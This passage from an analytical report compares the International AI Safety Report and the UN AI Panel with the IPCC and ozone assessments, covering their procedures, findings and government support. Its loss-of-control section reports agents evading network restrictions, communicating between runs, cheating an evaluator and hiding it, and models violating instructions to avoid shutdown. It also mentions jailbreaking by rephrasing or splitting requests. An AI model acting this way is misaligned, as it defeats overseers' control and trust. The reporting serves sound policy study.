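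This arrangement has produced findings that were awkward for particular countries. The panel's 2018 assessment reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that countries had agreed to stop producing. It said that emissions from eastern Asia had increased, and that nobody had yet identified the country or countries responsible for the global rise. Later studies traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

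The ozone scientists had two advantages that AI assessors lack. Monitoring stations can detect CFC-11 in the air without permission from the country that releases it, whereas outsiders cannot measure an unreleased AI model from a distance. A treaty had also already banned the chemical, so governments knew what to do with the finding.

### Speed, accuracy, candour and political ownership

The four procedures compare as follows:

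| Assessment | Who settles the text | Time taken | Governments' part in the wording | How it records disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | The Chair | About a year | Nominees comment | Range of views in the text; nominees may add a note |
| UN Panel | Its 40 members | Three months for the first report | None | General disclaimer; list of open questions |
| IPCC | Authors; for the summary, governments and authors together | Five to seven years | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Confidence terms; published comments; governments' objections on request |
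| Montreal Protocol panel | Authors and reviewers | About four years | None, but governments set the questions | Uncertainties in the text |

More rounds of review usually remove more errors. In climate science the delay does little harm, because the physics does not change between drafts. An AI assessment that went through the IPCC's full cycle would describe models that most people had stopped using, however carefully it was checked. The UN Panel's three months, with no outside review described, seem too short for a report that covers subjects from farming to child safety. The Safety Report's year is a reasonable compromise, though even a year is long in this field.

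Political ownership is harder to get quickly. Line-by-line approval helps create it, because a government whose delegates have argued over a sentence and accepted it will find it awkward to reject later. But this approval requires consensus, so it would give both the United States and China a veto over the summary. The United States, which objected to the UN Panel, could have used such a veto to stop the first report or empty it of content. While the two governments distrust each other this much, the ozone model looks more suitable, in which governments agree on the questions in advance and leave the answers to scientists. The Safety Report is already fairly close to this model. Government nominees helped shape the scope of the interim edition but had no control over its conclusions.

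### Whether consensus understates risk

Some climate researchers argue that the search for agreement makes assessments too mild. Bommasani, who otherwise admires the IPCC, accepts part of this criticism. Authors agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so they may leave out or play down extreme possibilities that policymakers also need to know about.

The best-known example is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range narrowed mainly because the IPCC knew more about some of the uncertainties and treated them differently. Both ranges left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not yet know how to model. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* later in 2007 that the drive for consensus had drawn attention away from this uncertainty. In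 2021 the IPCC warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions.

Defenders of the 2007 report can answer that it hid nothing, since its summary stated that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow and that larger values were possible. Many readers presumably remembered the numbers and forgot the caveat, but that suggests poor presentation more than dishonesty.

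The IPCC has also overstated dangers. In a 2007 chapter, it said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong, and it admitted the mistake in 2010. In its first report, in 1990, it projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate over the following three decades was closer to 0.2°C, partly because concentrations of some greenhouse gases grew more slowly than assumed.

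Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed the record in 2013 and still found that underestimates were more common than overestimates. They suggested that this was partly because scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist. If they are right, keeping governments away from the text would not solve the problem, and the ozone panel would have it too. One of their examples of excessive caution was the prediction of ozone loss over the Arctic.

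The climate record therefore suggests that consensus does not lower every estimate but tends to understate outcomes that experts cannot model well. This matters for AI because experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Jackson and colleagues add that the totals from risk models may be too low regardless of consensus, because the models cover only the scenarios that someone has chosen to study.

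The AI assessments give mixed evidence. The only dissent on the interim edition's page of differing views was Seoighe's, that the text was too gloomy. The UN Panel's members, who needed broad agreement, still wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They gave no probability, and almost anyone can accept "may". In AI, consensus therefore seems less likely to remove an extreme risk from the text than to leave it too vague for a government to tell whether to plan for it. A possible remedy is the IPCC's 2021 approach to sea level, which gave the extreme case its own sentence, with a number and an explicit statement of low confidence.

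### Proposals for other designs

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an early set of proposals after a workshop that July, with Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis as lead authors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises their recommendations. Pouget and Dennis wanted several complementary reports by different contributors, because countries differ in their priorities and expertise. A UN panel would cover benefits as well as risks, to interest as many governments as possible, and would involve policymakers much as the IPCC does. The Safety Report would continue to concentrate on the risks of advanced AI.

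Governments have since built most of this arrangement, but without the IPCC-style role for policymakers. Bommasani sees a danger in parallel efforts of this kind. Two teams may usefully check each other by reviewing the same studies, but they may split the field if each announces a scientific consensus. So far, a split has been unlikely because some of the same people work on both assessments.

Scholefield and colleagues attribute another proposal to researchers at the Oxford Martin School, under which AI safety institutes around the world would write regular reports together. The institutes test models themselves, so they could contribute evidence that the present writers have to get from companies. But they are government bodies, so their reports would be harder to present as independent. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but researchers had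 identified five Chinese organisations that did equivalent work between them.

Scientists can also agree on a text without a mandate from governments. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including academics, AI developers and officials, met on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The organisers then revised the draft through several rounds of written and spoken comments. The method was quick, but the question was also easier, since people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to study.

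Bommasani's own proposal is to use NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He distinguishes gathering and summarising evidence, which the Safety Report does well in his view, from forming a consensus, which no institution was doing when he wrote. (He finished the paper before the UN Panel existed and later added a note doubting its prospects.) He suggests three inexpensive trials:

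- a standing working group that would discuss disputed questions all year and report at the conference;
- a special track for papers that survey scientists' opinions or explain why studies conflict;
- public debates, with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

He would start with narrow technical questions. One is which safety tests are sound enough for a law to require. Another is whether governments should decide which models to regulate based on the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger.

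Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that its members disagree too much. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before years of work brought them closer. He concedes that the AI industry supplies much of the conference's money, many of its participants and some of its leaders, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but nearly every company researcher has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

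The surveys are the most useful part of the plan. They would count how many researchers hold each view, which neither existing assessment does, and they could be repeated every year at little cost. A conference cannot commit governments to anything, but Bommasani does not want it to replace the Safety Report, which could include the survey results alongside its own review of the evidence.

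## What the reports find and how quickly they date

The Safety Report of February 2026 and the UN Panel's report of July 2026 cover many of the same topics, but their cutoff dates for evidence are about five months apart. The Safety Report uses sources from before December 2025. The UN Panel's report could include results from the spring of 2026, by which time AI models had become much better at finding flaws in software. Some of the differences between the reports come from that gap, and others from what each one emphasises.

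### The Safety Report's findings

Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they could miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a simple mistake in a long task. Much of the recent progress came from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, but do not predict whether progress will continue at this rate.

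The reports sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The best-documented misuse is criminal use for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Even for these uses, nobody has systematic data on how common the harm is. In experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans, but the reports describe its real-world use for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread". In one security competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-associated groups already use such tools, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from them.

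Malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. They are more dangerous in agents, which may act on a mistake before anyone can step in. On systemic risks, the report finds no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. It also cites early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, and a small share show signs of increased loneliness.

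The findings on safeguards are mixed. It has become harder to trick a model into giving harmful answers, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Developers can make systems more robust by layering safeguards. This works less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, most of them voluntary. Because some safeguards are likely to fail, the report also covers ways for societies to absorb the damage, such as strengthening critical infrastructure.

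### What the UN Panel adds

The UN Panel gives far more space to benefits and the conditions under which people get them. One of its best examples is a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. On practice problems in mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. Those who had used the tutoring system largely avoided this, so the design of the tool mattered more than access to AI.

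The Panel also covers harms that the 2026 Safety Report leaves out or mentions only briefly. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with at least seven million speakers, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. The Panel links sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users, to severe mental health incidents and some deaths.

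The two reports differ on computer security mainly because of their dates. The Panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Both groups conclude that the ability to find vulnerabilities helps attackers and defenders, but the Panel had much stronger evidence that AI models have this ability.

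The reports disagree more about public information. The Panel states that AI-assisted disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem", a much stronger claim than the Safety Report's "not yet widespread". The Panel has strong laboratory evidence that AI can persuade people. One model trained to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. Its evidence from real elections is more limited. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, when unusually many elections were held. They will have missed some, but the count fits the Safety Report's more cautious wording better.

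When the Panel's co-chairs presented the report, Bengio spoke of deceptive AI behaviour and catastrophic harm, while Ressa warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers both concerns, which partly explains its breadth.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" because it leaves out the people who design and train them. The Panel does write elsewhere that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". But legislators are more likely to copy a definition than a passage from the middle of a report, so Salvaggio has a point about the definition's effect.

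### Loss of control, 2024 to 2026

The two groups' descriptions of loss of human control have changed more than most of their findings:

| Date | Assessment | What loss of control means | Current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim Safety Report | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced agents | "No significant loss of control risk" |
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report | "Hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI escapes everyone's control | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities |
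| February 2026 | Second Safety Report | AI operates "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | They lack the capabilities, "but they are improving in relevant areas" |
| July 2026 | UN Panel's Preliminary Report | No definition | Oversight mechanisms are "unable to adequately manage" the risk |
| September 2026 | UN Panel's first brief | Humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system | Stopping one incident is "no assurance" of control |

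Small changes in wording are informative too. The interim edition described some experts as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk. Eight months later, the equivalent phrase was "modest-likelihood". In the summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped the word "hypothetical" but kept the reassurance about current systems. The UN Panel dropped the reassurance as well, and reported that in laboratory tests AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

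The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

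Whether the February reassurance was wrong depends on the definition of losing control. The incident does not meet the Safety Report's test, because people stopped the agents and so there was a path to regaining control. By the Panel's September definition, OpenAI arguably did lose control for a time, because it was not reliably constraining its agents. The apparent escalation between February and September therefore comes partly from a lower threshold and partly from evidence that did not exist in February. A minister who read only the Safety Report would have had little reason to expect such an incident within months.

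The Panel's interpretation of the incident is also disputed. According to Bengio, the incident combined three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability.

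The criticism is somewhat unfair, since the Panel called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But the critics are right about the emphasis, because the Panel described the goals that agents pick up in training as the "more insidious and grave concern". Better isolation would probably have prevented the breach, but its absence does not explain why the agents concealed their cheating, which is the behaviour most likely to defeat safeguards in other settings. The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

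### Key Updates and thematic briefs

Both groups publish shorter documents between their main reports. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl released the first Key Update in October 2025, nine months after the first full Safety Report. They gave the reason in the title of their accompanying piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

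The second followed on 25 November 2025 and dealt with safeguards. It covered the extra protections developers had added against biological misuse, and advances in three techniques: training models on attempts to make them misbehave, removing dangerous material from training data, and monitoring how people use the models.

No Key Update seems to have followed the February 2026 edition. *Second key update* (2025), a page that Australia's Department of Industry revised in June 2026, still calls the November document the second of two. The Safety Report therefore had no published supplement when Mythos appeared in April or when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. This is a serious weakness in a series that Bengio and colleagues expanded because events were moving too fast.

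The UN Panel's brief responding to the July breach appeared on 21 September, about two months after the incident, as an "advance unedited version". The Panel says it will post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what changes. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, as long as governments notice the corrections.

The second brief, from November 2026, is about how countries can build the capacity to use AI. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel recommends no single route. It considers data the most reusable investment, though data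 currently attracts the least money.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reports the Panel's view that countries can in this way "sidestep many AI risks". They can avoid some risks, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, but an attacker can still use a frontier model to launch a cyberattack on a country that has never bought one.

In July, the Panel listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs, but it has covered none of them so far. It had left room for other subjects, and the Hugging Face breach was a good reason to depart from the list. Still, two briefs in five months can cover only a small part of what changes in the field.

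### How quickly a measurement ages

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a human about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That estimate may be out of date by December 2026.

Such figures use a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. The agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The "time horizon" is the human working time at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

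The UN Panel cites a study in which the horizon doubled every four to seven months. If *d* is the doubling time in months, a horizon of 30 minutes grows after *t* months to 30 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, ten months turn half an hour into 81 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, they turn it into 170 minutes. The Panel also reproduces a chart on which the horizon has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024:

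| Doubling time | Ten months after publication | Twelve months after the evidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 4.6 months | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 hours | 4.0 hours |

The right-hand column is probably fairer, because the evidence was at least two months old when the report came out. The Safety Report's own figures support a similar rate. A rise from under 10 minutes to about 30 in a year more than triples the length, which implies a doubling time of less than 7.6 months.

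Newer results are comparable only at the same success rate. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model it tested had a horizon of about an hour at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%. The Safety Report's half-hour figure presumably refers to the 80% level, since the best models of late 2025 had 50% horizons well over two hours. Comparing it with a new 50% figure would greatly exaggerate the progress.

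By December 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably". If it means roughly half the time, and the fourfold gap between task lengths at 50% and 80% success still holds, an eight-hour task at 50% corresponds to about two hours at 80%, which is within the projected range. This is a plausibility check rather than a measurement, because the gap varies a good deal between models. Even so, the half-hour figure is almost certainly several times too low for the end of 2026.

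The UN Panel's figures are also going out of date. In July, the panel gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using software tools. The tools make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

Other findings stay accurate for longer. Most of the world's languages will still have poor AI support next year, and open-weight models will still be impossible to recall. A government can rely on an assessment for findings like these well after its capability figures are out of date. The government should be more careful with conclusions that depend on those figures, including any statement that current systems cannot yet do something.

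### Dependence on developers' evidence

The best evidence about frontier models often comes from the companies that build them. The Safety Report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk in its reference list. Of the 12 sources it cites for examples of language systems, 11 have an asterisk. The exception is the source for Apertus, a Swiss public project. Companies are the natural source for descriptions of their own products, but the report also relies on their tests for biological risks and on their security analyses for evidence of how attackers use AI. The UN Panel's reference list doesn't mark company sources.

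The reports' dependence on AI developers for information is hard to avoid. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, by the UN Panel's count. They largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the thresholds above which they restrict a release, and no outside body verifies the results. Even national statistical offices need data from developers to measure how AI affects jobs and wages.

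The Panel's account of Mythos shows both the problem and a partial remedy. It cites Anthropic for the model's abilities and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for the results of using the model. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000% surge, though its own numbers imply more than 1,300%. Mozilla worked with Anthropic's model and was not a neutral tester, but its repairs to real bugs in its own product are better evidence than a benchmark score.

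A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate a capability to attract customers and investors, so readers cannot correct for company bias by simply assuming the worst. The Panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, and considers it a particular problem when employers attribute layoffs to the technology.

An honest company can also be wrong about its own model. Both groups report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, and the company would unknowingly publish a misleading result. Researchers are trying to detect this by training a second program to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than it usually does.

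For the brief on the Hugging Face breach, the Panel could draw on an independent investigation by METR as well as the two companies' disclosures, which is a better basis than the disclosures alone. The Panel also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which supports sharing incident reports more widely.

In a United Nations press release in July, Amandeep Singh Gill went too far in describing the report's findings on unequal benefits as "independently verified". The Panel had reviewed other people's studies without repeating them.

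### The UN Panel's evidence gaps

The UN Panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

| Subject | What the evidence shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | AI makes some well-defined tasks faster | Whether the gains add up across an economy |
| Jobs | Economies have created new kinds of work before | How widespread and how good the new work will be |
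| Biological and chemical misuse | AI is lowering the expertise that attackers need | How large the danger is |
| Environment | Demand for energy, water and minerals is rising | The full amount, for lack of standard measures |
| Supply chain | It runs from mining to hardware disposal | Its full effects |
| Governance instruments | More than 40 types exist | Which of them work |
| People and societies | Case studies and usage figures | Cumulative effects on culture, autonomy and cohesion |

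Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, the median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differ mainly about how the economy will absorb the technology, so better predictions of what AI can do would not settle the question.

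The evidence on jobs also conflicts. In American occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as a sign that institutions matter. Differences in method could also explain some of the gap, since the American figure covers a young and exposed group. Neither result provides much evidence about poorer countries, where many people work informally and researchers have done far fewer studies.

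More research would narrow several of these gaps. For example, governments could agree on a standard way to report AI's energy and water use without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. The gap on governance instruments may be the most awkward for governments. They already have codes, standards and laws, but some include no way to measure their effect, and others count only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained.

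## How governments back or reject the reports

Either assessment can be published even if a government refuses to support it, though the refusal may affect who acts on the findings. The clearest example of refusal is the United States, which supported the Safety Report of January 2025, declined to support the next edition, and voted against appointing the UN Panel's members in February 2026.

### What backing commits a government to

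A government that backs the Safety Report allows the report to list it as a backer and nominates an adviser, who comments on drafts and promotes the findings at home. Governments do not approve the text line by line, so backing the report does not mean accepting every sentence. It also does not oblige a government to change a law, spend money or restrict a company.

At the UN, governments have no vote on the Panel's findings. When the Panel's first report came out, Guterres said it was going to every government that morning, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The United States therefore received the same text as the governments that had voted for the Panel's members, and each government could decide what to do next.

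Backing the reports does little to restrict a government, as the European Union shows. The EU supports both assessments, and according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), its representative in Geneva in July 2026 stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. That summer the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those obligations mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so the delay did not contradict the reports. But the EU's support for the reports gave opponents of the delay no way to prevent it.

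### The American shift

The first full Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, so the previous administration had done nearly all of the American work on it. The Trump administration stayed involved at first, and a Commerce Department lawyer still held the American seat on the Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025. In August, the United States let the resolution that created the UN Panel pass by consensus, which means that no government asked for a vote, though some may not have supported it.

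By February 2026 the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version, Bengio confirmed. About 30 countries and international organisations supported it, including Britain, China and the EU. The Commerce Department did not explain the refusal. American officials may have disliked the content, or they may not have wanted to back any international document of this kind, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

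Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave some support to both explanations at the New Delhi summit later in February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (White House text, Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local, and that policies built around "speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also compared AI to nuclear power, and said fear had kept nuclear power from fulfilling its promise for decades. "Speculative" poorly describes the fraud and cyberattacks in the Safety Report, but Kratsios did not dispute any particular finding.

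The United States still endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global structures. On that reading, it could also have backed the Safety Report, which is voluntary and non-binding. It may have treated the two differently because the summit focused on adoption and development, while the report focuses on risk.

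| Date | Decision | American position | What support involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report | Supported | A nominee who comments and promotes the findings |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | Did not sign | Voluntary aims |
| August 2025 | Resolution creating the UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Let it pass | Agreement that both should exist |
| February 2026 | Second Safety Report | Declined to sign | As for the first |
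| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN Panel's members | Voted against | Approval of 40 names |
| February 2026 | Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Voluntary aims |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue, Geneva | Sent a White House adviser | Attendance |

### The vote on the UN Panel's members

The United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the AI panel. The General Assembly often fills expert bodies without one, and did so at the same meeting when it appointed two people, one of them American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body. The vote on the AI panel was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did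 Russia and China, Newsday reported.

Seventy-two of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The meeting record contains no explanation, and delegations miss votes for many reasons. The 117 votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the membership, which is short of the near-unanimity that a score of 117 to 2 suggests.

The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the American view, the UN should limit itself to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, added that the United States would rather work with "like-minded nations" that share its values.

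The charge of overreach fits Secretary-General Guterres better than it fits the Panel, which cannot regulate anything and whose terms forbid it to prescribe policy. At the launch in July, Guterres drew a "single lesson" from the Panel's report: the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have over it. A government that opposes such rules has a reason to object to the Panel, because others will cite its evidence in support of them. But the same reasoning would count against any assessment with alarming results, however sound. The United States objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", so it could in principle accept a different one.

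Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and said the bloc had consistently asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Many of those countries could not produce a comparable assessment themselves.

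Ukraine supported the Panel and joined a statement welcoming it, which Cyprus made on behalf of the EU and others. But Ukraine abstained in the vote on the Panel's members because it objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member. It said he has close links to Russian institutions, including a senior position at a state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without also opposing the other 39. The meeting record does not include reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

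Some supporters asked the Panel for something in return. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Bengio answered part of this request when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the members had divided into seven working groups and could read each other's drafts and attend each other's meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, took urgent decisions. These details explain how the Panel organised its work, but not how it handles disagreements between members, which is the more difficult part of Britain's request.

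### China's preference for UN forums

China backs both assessments but puts most of its diplomatic effort into the UN and an organisation of its own. After the vote in February, its representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (李 and 谢, 2026) reports how foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun explained this priority in October. Guo said that fairer global governance requires developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice. Guo also said they should gain the basic abilities to develop AI on their own, in ways that suit their conditions, and linked this to respect for "digital sovereignty". Guo pointed to a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that China promoted in 2024 and that passed by consensus.

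China also has practical reasons for this preference. It is not a member of the G7, but in the General Assembly every country has one vote and China often sides with the large bloc of developing countries. Capacity-building also suits Chinese companies, whose open-weight models poorer countries can download and adapt cheaply. Kratsios also used the word "sovereignty" in New Delhi, but he used it to recommend that countries buy American systems and run them under local control. Both governments are appealing to the same countries, and each defines independence in a way that favours its own suppliers.

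Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, who attended both events, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

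WAICO has since grown to 38 founding members, and in November China became the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The foreign ministry was then still speaking of preparations to bring the organisation into operation. After the signing, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* described WAICO's leadership and governance as unfinished. As of the beginning of December 2026, WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters city and a list of members, but has produced little or no work that could be used to judge it.

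Experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July, under rules that keep speakers anonymous, described the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as more of an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments, with no Western and few African participants. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African countries among the founders, so the remark about Africa looks mistaken. The criticism about commitments is harder to answer, because almost any government could accept the agreement's aims, which according to Xinhua are to promote cooperation and governance and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

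Some of the experts worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, would together split AI governance into two camps. Kazakhstan, at least, has not chosen between them, joining Pax Silica in June 2026 and signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Scientific assessment doesn't appear to be among WAICO's tasks, so it is more a possible rival to the Global Dialogue than to the UN Panel.

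### What American withdrawal changed

Withdrawal seems to have changed the reports very little. Scientists at American institutions still write for both bodies, and the largest American developers reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. None of them needed the US government's approval to take part.

In practice, the Commerce Department no longer appears to have anyone responsible for promoting the reports' findings in the United States. The writers also lose a possible source of evidence within the American government. Tanner and colleagues write that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to some frontier models for up to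 30 days before release.

Results from these tests would be a valuable check on what companies publish about their own models. The United States may not have shared unpublished results even when it backed the Safety Report, so it is unclear how much the report's writers have lost. But the American government is learning more about unreleased models just as it has become less involved in the international assessments.

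Money is a smaller issue so far, because the United States is not one of the UN Panel's listed donors. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, crediting a retreat in Madrid with making the first report possible. A large American contribution would help, but it would also strengthen the complaint that rich countries finance a body meant to serve everyone. In its commentary on the report, Fudan University already makes a mild version of this complaint, asking that donor support bring shared ownership as well as an agenda.

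### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

Bengio's team published both full editions of the Safety Report shortly before a summit, so that leaders would have the evidence when they met. Meanwhile, the summits were focusing less on AI risks. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios later put it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, while China signed it. Britain was running the Safety Report's secretariat at the time, so a government can refuse a summit text without rejecting the science.

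According to Brookings, the New Delhi summit a year later focused mainly on the spread of AI, its adoption and its use for development. Safety did not return to the centre of the agenda, even though the second Safety Report had found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. India's choice was understandable, since many of the governments it invited worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Still, if the reports were timed to make the summits concentrate on risk, the timing did not work at either summit.

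### The Global Dialogue in Geneva
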